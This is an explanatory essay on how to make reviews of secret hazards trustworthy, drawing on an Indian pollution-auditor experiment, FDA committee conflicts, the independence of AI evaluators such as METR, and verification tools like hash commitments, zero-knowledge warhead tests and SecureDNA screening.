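It is easier to suspect a reviewer of bias than to measure the effects of that bias. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the best experiment on those effects. It tested what happens when factories in the Indian state of Gujarat no longer choose and pay their own auditors.

Under the ordinary system, each plant hired a private auditor to measure its pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. Each audit team needed certain technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. No audit firm could inspect the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could revoke dishonest auditors' certificates. But a plant could often buy an audit for less than the measurements would have cost to take, so some auditors were presumably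 making up their numbers.

The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to have such audits. Duflo and colleagues randomly put about half of them (233, according to 3ie, which funds evaluations of this kind) into a new system with four changes:

1. The plant had to use an auditor assigned to it at random.
2. The auditor received a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
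3. An independent agency repeated a random sample of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditor knew there was a 20% chance of this.
4. In the second year, the auditor's pay depended partly on how well the two sets of readings agreed.

In the ordinary system, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely put a plant within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they looked less suspicious than a spotless result. Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. Apparently their managers realised that the regulator would now get more reliable reports.

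Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and Duflo and colleagues still found the improvement when they compared these auditors' reports across the two systems. The same people reported more honestly about one factory than about another, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. This weakens the case for relying mainly on vetting people's characters.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They did find other evidence that rewarding accuracy helped in the second year. The random assignment may have done little without someone to repeat the measurements, or the repeat measurements may have worked only because the plants couldn't dismiss the auditors.

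### Votes on new drugs

The evidence is less clear for expert panels, which have to judge more than a meter reading. The FDA asks committees of outside experts whether to approve drugs, and records how each member votes. Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, compared almost 16,000 votes, cast by 1,379 members over 15 years, with the financial interests those members had reported.

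In a study published in The Milbank Quarterly (2016), a member with no financial ties had about a 52% chance of voting for the company seeking approval. The chance was about 63% for a member with ties to that company but not to its competitors, and about 84% for one who sat on the company's advisory board but not on a competitor's. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no clear bias. The journal described this result as surprising.

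Nobody assigned these ties at random. A company may invite doctors onto its advisory board because they already like its drugs, and some of them would then have voted the same way without the money. The study therefore supports treating an exclusive tie as a warning sign, but it can't measure how many votes the money changed.

A later paper seems to disagree. Gaffney (2015), in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*, reports that the paper found little practical effect on the outcomes of committee votes. Both findings can be true. If 2 members of an 18-member committee have exclusive ties, and each is 11 percentage points more likely to favour the company, the company gains about a fifth of a vote on average, which would rarely change a decision. But if one person with such ties reviews the evidence alone, the verdict itself is 11 points more likely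 to favour the company. Secret reviews often use small teams to limit leaks, so one member's bias has more effect on the result.

### Rechecking a secret verdict

The Gujarat result depended on a second person being able to measure the same chimney and get a comparable number. This kind of check works for secret questions with definite answers, such as what a laboratory keeps in its freezer, but no instrument measures whether a paper is too dangerous to publish. If a second reviewer disagrees with the first about that, the first may have been biased, or the evidence may support more than one interpretation.

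The number of visits also mattered. An audit team in Gujarat could inspect up to 15 plants a year, visiting each three times. If each of those 45 visits had a 20% chance of a recheck, the team would expect about nine rechecks a year. At the same rate, a reviewer who gives one secret verdict a year would wait an average of five years for the first recheck. Deterring biased verdicts would therefore require rechecking a much larger share of all verdicts, perhaps every important one.

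Adding a second reader would expose the secret to more people. The holder could limit the risk by choosing someone who already has access to similar material, though that person is likely to come from the same small circle as the first reader.

The drug study applies more easily in one respect, because it concerned experts judging technical evidence that they could honestly disagree about. But Pham-Kanter needed a record of each member's vote and interests. When the NSABB voted on Fouchier's paper, it published only the totals, so nobody could have used its official statements to repeat the analysis for the board.

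### A small circle of AI evaluators

The people best able to evaluate frontier AI models tend to know one another. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluators are too close to the top companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee also recently left to work at METR.

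METR told Curi that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. That helps, but knowing when he and OpenAI first discussed his joining would help more. AI companies and safety officials also told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the companies are well suited to judging what the models can do.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a shared research centre that also hosted some of those employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes this disclosure and argues that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to recuse itself from reviewing Anthropic, since an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as conflicted. That is a fair standard to aim for,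 but accounting has far more qualified people to choose from.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) extends the complaint to money and careers. He traces how billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support evaluators, while staff move among all three. He asks how people would feel if the companies sold oil and the evaluators depended on charities linked to oil investors. The comparison is a little unfair, because many of these donors gave money out of fear of what AI might do and, if anything, may have biased the evaluators towards alarm. But people who think the dangers are exaggerated have as much reason to object to that bias as others have to object to leniency.

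The AI Evaluator Forum, a group formed by twelve research organisations, has published a standard for independent evaluations called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman looks for gaps in the standard in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). The AEF-1 checklist covers whether evaluation staff work for the company or a direct competitor at the same time, but it doesn't specifically cover a job they left last month, past consulting work or an offer they are considering. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

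He gives real examples. One person left OpenAI for METR and then worked on METR's May 2026 report, which covered OpenAI among other companies, but the report's checklist doesn't mention that recent job. The METR evaluator who discussed a job with Anthropic didn't count as employed by both, so the checklist answer was "No", though METR disclosed the talks anyway. AEF-1 has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts, which an honest evaluator could take to cover such cases, but it leaves the evaluator to decide what is relevant.

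### Who pays the evaluators

Three nonprofit or private evaluators handle funding differently. METR relies on donations and has taken no funding from AI companies. It also refuses gifts made by frontier companies' employees or at their direction. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* allows such gifts but requires the organisation to publish what share of its revenue comes from them. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) favours charging for the work, as evaluators in older industries do.

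| Evaluator | Money from AI companies | Money from their employees | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | None, but it accepts significant free use of models | Refused from frontier companies' employees | Discloses conflicts it can't remove |
| Transluce | Allowed with disclosure, but none received in 2025 | In 2025, 32% of revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees | Excludes staff with a significant financial interest in the developer |
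| Apollo Research | Generally asks clients for a market-rate fee | No rule stated in its published norms | Refuses pay that depends on the result, and other grants from companies it evaluates |

Apollo's approach lets everyone see who is paying for what. But it is also the closest to the ordinary system in Gujarat, where the plant chose and paid its auditor. Refusing pay that depends on the result rules out a crude bribe, but a client can still hire someone else next time. Transluce's donors gave from their personal holdings without conditions, and Transluce had done no paid evaluations by November 2026. Still, it gets nearly a third of its revenue from one company's employees, so losing their donations would matter.

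METR's rules on money are the strictest of the three. Free use of models is harder to give up, because METR needs them for its evaluations, though it also uses them for its own research and engineering. It could in principle pay for models already on sale, but it could not buy access to an unreleased model or to a company's records.

That dependence has already affected what METR publishes. In its May 2026 report, METR says its need for good working relationships with companies influenced the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. Companies could withdraw without an announcement at any point before approving the use of their private information. METR set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its main assessment.

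Leaving out a weak and marginal claim is good editing, but a reviewer with nothing to lose might have worked harder to find out whether it was true. METR stands by its conclusions and says that future assessments need clearer standards for disclosure. METR was honest to admit all this, and its admission is much better evidence of pressure than an outsider's suspicion would be.

METR's conflict policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, has staff write down the full details of a conflict and what the person involved did, then ask whether a reasonable person outside METR would trust the assessment materially less after reading them. The test is useful, but METR's own staff have to imagine the outsider's reaction. METR could instead show the details to a few real outsiders, who wouldn't need to see any of the company's secrets to answer.

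### A research chair joins Anthropic

People who oversee public research can have similar conflicts even if they aren't evaluators. Matt Clifford chairs ARIA, a British public body that funds ambitious research, and used to advise the prime minister on AI. In 2026 Anthropic appointed him to a global lobbying role, and he intended to remain ARIA's chair.

On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister that this "creates a clear conflict of interest". In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked what assessment the government had made before agreeing that he could keep both positions, and what would stop him from passing on commercially valuable information, intentionally or not. She also asked whether a conflict could ever be too serious for recusal to solve. She did not accuse him of having passed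 anything on.

Her last question is the hardest. Recusal means stepping aside from a decision, and it works well when a conflict affects one item on a long agenda. Much of ARIA's research involves AI, so a chair who stepped aside whenever Anthropic might benefit could miss a large part of the job. Even when he didn't vote, he would still know what he had read in other companies' confidential applications.

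### What might work better

Random assignment has the best evidence behind it, at least as part of the Gujarat package. For classified material, a government could clear a pool of experts in advance and draw names for each review, so that the agency under review would not pick its own reviewers. AI companies would find random assignment harder to accept, because each would have to open its records to any evaluator in the pool, including one that also works with its rivals. There may also be too few qualified organisations for a random draw to make much difference. If only two can do a certain kind of assessment and one has a conflict of interest, only the other can be chosen.

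Pooled funding would help evaluators that charge fees. Governments could collect money from all the large developers and pay evaluators from the common fund, so that no single company could reward a favorable verdict. This would do less for METR, whose main worry is losing access. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to protect evaluators from retaliation and to support funding that would continue after an unflattering result. These terms are sensible, although several signatories work for evaluators and were partly describing the terms on which they would like to work.

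Fixed terms are easy to introduce but seem weak on their own. Gujarat already limited how long an audit firm could work for one plant, yet auditors still falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. A new auditor who hopes to win the next contract has much the same incentive as the old one. Fixed terms are more useful for protecting a reviewer from dismissal, provided the holder can't shorten or renew them.

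Another option is for the holder to admit an adversarial pair, two reviewers who start out on opposite sides and write down together what they agree on and what evidence divides them. The Forum's letter makes a milder proposal, that each company admit several evaluators and let them publish how their conclusions differ. For the bird flu papers, a virologist who wanted publication and a security specialist who opposed it could have produced a more useful public statement than the count of 12 to 6. Neither the Gujarat experiment nor the drug study tested adversarial pairs, but the drug study gives the idea a little support, since members with ties on both sides showed no clear bias.

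Ties to several companies are a weaker safeguard against bias in AI than in drug review. Drug companies compete, so an adviser with ties to two of them has some reason to be fair to both. But all the leading AI developers might lose money if reviewers concluded that frontier AI is too dangerous to build so quickly, so an evaluator that works with four of them isn't necessarily more independent than one that works with a single company. A real opponent would have to come from outside the industry, and companies would probably be most reluctant to admit that person.

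### Experts with ties

Excluding everyone with a tie could make the reviews worse, though it would be simpler. *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016), another study of the FDA's committees, considers the possibility that people with ties to industry also tend to have more expertise. Companies want advice from the people who know the most, so excluding their advisers may also exclude some of the best judges. The study therefore tries to estimate each member's skill separately from their bias.

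The same is likely to be true of secret hazards. Someone who has trained a frontier model knows where to look for evidence of a problem, and a virologist who has worked with H5N1 can tell how much skill an experiment needs. Rockefeller had no apparent stake in the NSA's programme, but he couldn't evaluate it without help.

One compromise is to let conflicted experts explain the evidence but not decide what follows from it. Bak-Coleman cites the rules of the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, under which a panel member with a relevant tie, even to a competitor, can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects. In a closed meeting, the expert would still have considerable influence, because the voters might have no other source of technical knowledge. The voters would need at least two such experts, with different ties.

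The Gujarat experiment offers more support for keeping knowledgeable reviewers. The auditors had the same training and industry connections in both halves of the experiment, and they became far more accurate once the plants could no longer hire, pay or dismiss them. A government may therefore improve secret reviews more by taking the choice of reviewer away from the holder than by searching for experts who have never worked with a holder.

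## What the public can check, and how much a secret review should change its mind

When a panel that has read secret evidence says a project is safe, outsiders usually can't tell how good the panel was, but they still have to decide how much less to worry. The simple arithmetic below helps, though its figures are only illustrative.

### What an all-clear is worth

Suppose that 10% of projects of a certain kind are unacceptably dangerous. A good panel flags 80% of the dangerous ones and, by mistake, 10% of the safe ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the chance that a project is dangerous even though the panel cleared it:

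P(dangerous, given an all-clear) = P(all-clear, given dangerous) × P(dangerous) ÷ P(all-clear)

= (0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.02 ÷ 0.83 ≈ 2.4%

If 100 of 1,000 projects are dangerous, the good panel clears 20 of the dangerous ones and 810 of the 900 safe ones. So 20 of the 830 cleared projects are dangerous.

Now suppose that the holder has captured the panel, which flags only 20% of dangerous projects and 2% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 projects, 100 of them dangerous, it clears 80 dangerous projects and 882 safe ones. Its all-clear therefore lowers the chance that a project is dangerous only slightly, from 10% to about 8.3%.

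A reader who thinks the two kinds of panel are equally likely ends up at about 5.6%. This is slightly closer to the figure for a captured panel than to the other figure, because captured panels give more all-clears, so hearing one raises the chance that the panel is captured from 50% to about 54%.

| Reader's confidence that the panel is good | Chance of danger after an all-clear | Chance of danger after a warning |
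|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.4% | 47% |
| 80% | 3.7% | 47% |
| 50% | 5.6% | 48% |
| 0% | 8.3% | 53% |

The last column hardly changes because a captured panel seldom gives a warning, and when it does, the evidence is probably hard to ignore. A reader who knows nothing about a panel can therefore take its warnings almost at face value but should discount its reassurance. This assumes the panel leans towards reassurance. If its members or funders gain from alarm, the reader should discount its warnings instead.

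The right conclusion also depends on what a person believed before the review. Someone who initially saw a 50% chance that the project was dangerous would still put the chance at about 18% after an all-clear from the good panel. Two people who disagreed strongly beforehand can both update correctly and still disagree.

### Two reviewers, one briefing

If a second good panel clears the same project, and its mistakes are independent of the first panel's, the chance that the project is dangerous falls from 2.4% to about 0.5%. But reviewers of secret evidence often rely on the same briefing, so they can make the same mistake.

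Suppose the briefings for 10 of the 100 dangerous projects leave out the decisive fact, so those projects look exactly like safe ones. A good reviewer will clear nine of those 10, the same rate as for safe projects. If the reviewer still clears 20 dangerous projects overall, a single all-clear still leaves a 2.4% chance that the project is dangerous. But a second all-clear from someone with the same briefing lowers that chance only to about 1.3%. Even a hundred reviewers could not get it below about 1.1%, because 10 dangerous projects and 900 safe ones look the same to anyone with only the briefing.

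The American intelligence agencies that judged COVID-19's origin had this problem. A second reviewer helps more by gathering its own evidence, as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did when it tested the type H bacterium.

### When silence is bad news

Often there is no verdict, and the company or agency says nothing. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why silence should count against the person keeping quiet. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes a model in which buyers expect that any information a salesman withholds about a product is unfavourable.

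Suppose many AI companies are spread evenly over a danger scale from 1 (safest) to 5, and each knows its own score and can prove it at no cost. If all of them kept quiet, outsiders would assume the average, 3, so the companies that score 1 or 2 gain by publishing. The average among the silent companies is then 4, which gives those that score 3 a reason to publish. That raises the average to 4.5, so those that score 4 publish too. Only the companies that score 5 stay silent, and outsiders can infer their score from their silence, a result economists call unravelling.

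*Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) summarises the conditions: disclosure must have no downside, and outsiders must know that the company has the information. Information hazards don't meet the first condition.

Suppose that half the companies at each danger level can't publish their evidence safely, and outsiders can't tell which half. Silence then no longer identifies the most dangerous companies. Companies that score 4 or 5 will keep quiet even if they could safely publish, and the average score among all silent companies is only about 3.4. A company can use the safety excuse falsely as long as outsiders find it believable in general.

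Commercial secrets have a similar effect. Zhu explains in *Verrecchia (1983)*, a set of slides on a well-known disclosure model, that when information could help competitors, traders can't be sure a firm is withholding it because the news is bad. Anthropic gave this kind of commercial reason for its cuts to METR's assessment.

Assuming the worst whenever a company keeps quiet would be a bad policy for hazards, even where it got companies to disclose, because careful companies would accept the damage to their reputations while careless ones published dangerous details. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that this policy can force every company to disclose unless some would lose more by disclosing than by letting people believe the worst.

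People seem more likely to be too trusting of silence than too suspicious of it. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports laboratory experiments in which one player had private information and chose whether to reveal it. These players revealed good news and hid bad news. Many of the other players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback, which the public rarely gets about a secret hazard.

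An intermediary can help by checking companies' claims that they can't publish their evidence safely. If a reviewer who had read the evidence could reliably say which companies could publish safely, those companies' silence would again count against them. The reviewer wouldn't have to reveal any of the evidence, or even judge how dangerous each company was.

### Why a certifier might say little

But intermediaries have their own interests. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) studies certifiers who learn a seller's private information and choose how much to tell buyers. Under certain conditions, a certifier with no competitors does best by revealing only whether quality is above a minimum standard, and it can still keep a large share of the gains from trade.

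This works because buyers think very badly of a seller who refuses certification, so sellers will pay even for a pass that gives buyers very little information. If the certifier published exact scores, sellers with poor scores would be less willing to pay.

*Coarse Grades* gives everyday examples. The voluntary Energy Star label on American appliances shows only that a product met an energy standard, whereas the mandatory EnergyGuide label on large appliances gives the expected energy use and cost. Underwriters Laboratory, which passes or fails products, typically keeps the exact test results confidential.

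An evaluator that takes no fees but depends on a company's goodwill could have a similar reason to be vague. Lizzeri's model suggests that ordinary incentives can produce short, bland verdicts even if everyone involved is honest, though it doesn't show that any AI evaluator behaves this way.

Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. That supports letting several evaluators into each company, unless they compete to please it, as some auditors in Gujarat seem to have done.

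More detailed tests don't always tell the public more. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) compares the test a profit-seeking certifier would choose with the one a regulator who cared only about transparency would choose. The regulator prefers a less precise test than the certifier does, because more sellers then get certified and buyers learn more overall. By the same reasoning, a rough assessment of every AI company could be more useful than a detailed assessment of the one company that volunteered.

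### What outsiders can verify

Outsiders can't inspect the evidence, but they can often inspect the arrangements for reviewing it. They can judge a sign of quality by how easily a captured panel could produce it. A sign that any panel can easily produce shouldn't change a reader's confidence. But if good panels show a sign four times as often as captured ones, a reader who started with even odds should become 80% confident that the panel is good. In the earlier example, the chance of danger after an all-clear then falls from 5.6% to 3.7%.

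| What outsiders can look for | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of reference | Which question the holder asked | Whether that was the right question |
| Reviewers' names | Who is answerable for the verdict, and whose training and public ties others can look up | Private ties, and how hard each person looked |
| Votes and dissents | How far the reviewers agreed and, if they give reasons, what divided them | Which side was right |
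| A statement of what they saw | What evidence they say the verdict rests on | What the holder never showed them |
| A redaction log | That something is missing, and roughly what kind of thing | Whether the holder needed to remove it |
| Whether findings rest on removed material | Which conclusions readers can't fully check for themselves | Whether the hidden material supports those conclusions |
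| A release date | That the holder has made a promise that people can later hold it to | Everything in the document until that date |
| Past accuracy | How earlier verdicts turned out | Whether this case resembles the earlier ones |

Most of these signs are statements by the holder or the reviewers, and could be invented or mistaken. Names help because outsiders can check with the people named. With a list of names, a reporter could have found out in a few phone calls that no government committee had approved the type H papers.

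Dissents with reasons are probably among the hardest signs of independence for a captured panel to fake, because the holder of the secret would usually prefer no dissent. Unanimity is harder to interpret, as the bird flu board's first vote showed.

A redaction log such as METR's could also make the holder's excuse easier to test if the holder had to claim a hazard or a commercial secret separately for each redaction, because some of those claims would be harder to defend than others.

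A panel's past accuracy would be the best guide to its reliability if enough of its verdicts could be checked. In the example, a good panel is four times as likely as a captured one to have flagged a project that later proves dangerous. Two such successes would raise the odds that a panel is good from even to 16 to 1. But only one project in ten is dangerous, so a panel that gave one verdict a year would face such a case about once a decade. If officials cancel a project after a warning, nobody may ever find out whether the warning was right. New evidence can also take a long time to appear, as it did for the Ruina panel's verdict on the 1979 flash.

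Panels could build a track record faster by making smaller predictions with dates attached, such as what the next round of tests will find. If a prediction is too sensitive to publish, the panel can at least commit to its wording.

### A hash that fixes a sealed report

Cryptography can replace some of this trust with proof. The methods below can show that a stated property holds, but not that it is the right one to check.

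The simplest uses a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string. A reviewer could use it like this:

1. The reviewer finishes the secret report and adds some random characters, so that nobody can find the text by guessing.
2. The reviewer runs the file through the formula and publishes the resulting string, or hash, but not the report.
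3. When the danger has passed, the reviewer releases the report with the random characters.
4. Anyone can run that file through the same formula and check that the result matches the published hash.

It is practically impossible to work out a long, unpredictable file from its hash, or to find a different file with the same hash. A match between a report and a hash published earlier therefore proves that the report existed when the hash was published and that nobody has changed it since.

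Anthropic used this method in April 2026 to support its claims about a model that had found thousands of serious software flaws. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, published 15 hashes of documents about flaws and ways to exploit them. They promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to those responsible for the software.

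That is a good release date because it depends on a definite event and has an outer limit. But outsiders may not know when Anthropic reported a particular flaw, so they can't always tell when the deadline falls. Publishing the reporting date beside each hash would fix this.

Carlini and colleagues admit that the hashes prove nothing about what is in the files, which "could be empty". Someone could also publish hashes of several contradictory predictions and later reveal only the correct one. To prevent this, a reviewer would have to say at the start how many sealed predictions there are and promise to open them all.

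METR could publish a hash of its unredacted assessment of Anthropic. If a regulator or the British parliamentary committee ever received the unredacted version, it could use the hash to check that the company had not edited the text. METR could also publish a separate hash for each removed passage, which would let Anthropic release the passages one at a time. The hashes would not show whether METR's estimate was right.

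### The warhead test

An arms-control treaty might require inspectors to confirm that an object is a real nuclear warhead before a country dismantles it, but the country can't let them see the design. One solution is a machine that measures the warhead and displays only a green or red light. However, the inspectors may suspect that the country has rigged the machine, and the country may suspect that the machine is recording secrets.

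*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) proposed verifying warheads without recording the secret. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The three published a later version in *Nature* as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014).

Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains the idea with an example in which Alice wants to prove to Bob that two cups hold the same number of marbles, N, without revealing N. She prepares two buckets that she says each contain 100 − N marbles. Bob decides which cup she empties into which bucket, then counts the marbles in each bucket. If both buckets hold 100, the cups probably matched, and Bob still doesn't know N. If Alice prepared different buckets to hide a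 difference between the cups, Bob has a 50% chance of catching her each time they run the test.

The warhead test replaces marbles with neutrons, particles that can pass through a warhead:

1. The host privately prepares sets of detectors. Each contains a liquid in which neutrons leave visible bubbles. The host gives each set a "negative" of the real warhead, with more bubbles wherever the warhead would block more neutrons.
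2. The host presents a reference warhead, which the inspector already accepts as real, along with the object to be tested.
3. The inspector chooses which set of detectors goes with which object.
4. Neutrons pass through each object and add bubbles to the detectors behind it.
5. The inspector counts the bubbles. If the object matches the negative, every detector shows about the same total, which both sides agreed in advance.

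The inspector learns nothing about the design from a successful test because the count is what everyone expected. A host who brings a fake and a matching negative has to hope the inspector pairs them up. According to Glaser (2015), the inspector's confidence rises from 50% after one round to 95% after five.

In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tried this with metal blocks instead of a warhead. They arranged two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium under a cover and placed seven detectors behind them. The matching arrangement produced about 1,200 bubbles in each detector, apart from random variation. The experiment clearly exposed three of the four fakes. The result for the fourth, in which an aluminium cube replaced a steel one, was less certain because a count that uneven would occur by chance about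 1.3% of the time. Philippe and colleagues suggested stricter criteria or repeated tests for differences that small.

The demonstration used one angle and one neutron energy, so it falls far short of a treaty inspection. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia, one of the American weapons laboratories, point out a more basic limit in their review, *Zero Knowledge Protocol*. If nobody has authenticated the reference warhead, all the objects could match because they are all empty containers. Glaser and colleagues had sensibly suggested taking the reference from a deployed missile, but inspectors would then have to guard it or track it continuously between tests.

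If an object doesn't match or is misaligned, the bubbles reveal part of the negative and therefore part of the design. The host might reasonably refuse to repeat a failed test, even though the inspector's confidence depends on repetition.

Marleau and colleagues explain that in a classic zero-knowledge proof, Bob can't pass his certainty to a third person, who might suspect that he and Alice invented the whole exchange. A citizen who reads that a warhead passed would be that third person, and would still have to trust the inspector even though the inspector would need to trust the host less.

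### A proof that anyone can check

Some digital zero-knowledge proofs avoid that last problem because the prover can publish them for anyone to check. In March 2026, Google announced that a future quantum computer could break the cryptography protecting most cryptocurrencies with about a twentieth of the hardware researchers had expected. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) explain that Google published a proof of its estimates but kept the underlying design secret.

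The proof depended on the software that checked it. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) reports that flaws in that software let a false claim pass, although Google's own result was sound. Google has since fixed the flaws.

The design stayed secret for about two months. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026), who co-wrote the Google paper, congratulates André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, on matching it with the help of the Google team's earlier papers. Gidney had expected someone to match it within the year. He argues that announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem, and that knowing a solution exists makes it easier to find. He now thinks the team should publish openly.

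These are Bostrom's attention hazard and idea hazard, and better cryptography can't remove them. A zero-knowledge proof can hide how to do something, but it must reveal that someone can do it. It is therefore better suited to warhead inspections, where everyone already knows that warheads exist.

### Checking DNA orders without reading them

SecureDNA, a free system that screens orders for custom DNA, has to keep both customers' sequences and the list of sequences it looks for secret. Customers' sequences may be trade secrets, and publishing the full list could help people avoid detection. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes how SecureDNA compares the two without revealing either.

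An ordinary hash wouldn't work, because the system checks short pieces of DNA and someone could hash huge numbers of possible pieces until one matched. SecureDNA adds a secret key that no single computer holds:

1. The DNA maker's software cuts the order into short overlapping pieces.
2. It disguises each piece with a random number and sends it to several key servers, each of which holds only a share of the key. In one example, any three of five servers can do the calculation together.
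3. The software removes its random number from the result. This leaves a coded version of the piece, which the key servers never see.
4. The software sends the coded pieces to a database of hazards that SecureDNA has coded with the same key. If there is a match, the database can tell the maker to refuse the order.
5. The database returns a signed, dated record of the check, including which version of the hazard list it used.

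Baum and colleagues tested the system on 67 million letters of DNA from makers in the United States, Europe and China. It would have refused 0.41% of the genes, all of which came from a hazard or a close relative. This is good evidence that the system seldom refuses orders from innocent customers, but the trial didn't measure how many dangerous orders it would miss.

A maker can use the signed record to show a regulator that it screened an order against a current list. The record proves nothing about orders the maker never submitted for screening, and Baum and colleagues acknowledge that owners of some DNA-making machines can opt out.

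Outside researchers also found weaknesses unrelated to the underlying mathematics. Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, reported that the servers could not confirm who was connecting to them, although the DNA maker's software could confirm which servers it had reached. This weakened the limits on queries per user, which help keep the hazard list secret. SecureDNA fixed the problem in a later version. Sherman and colleagues could find it because most of the code was public, but they could not examine the private monitoring that SecureDNA also relies on.

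Published accounts differ on whether anyone can read the whole hazard list. Baum and colleagues write that, by design, nobody knows all of it in readable form, whereas Sherman and colleagues describe a curator who does. If nobody can read the list, nobody can directly review it for omissions. Even with a curator, makers and the public would depend on the curator's judgment about which sequences belong there. SecureDNA's team told Sherman and colleagues that most known hazards already appear in public documents, so outside biologists could review that part of the list without special access. Someone else would still have to check the few newly discovered hazards that are not yet widely known.
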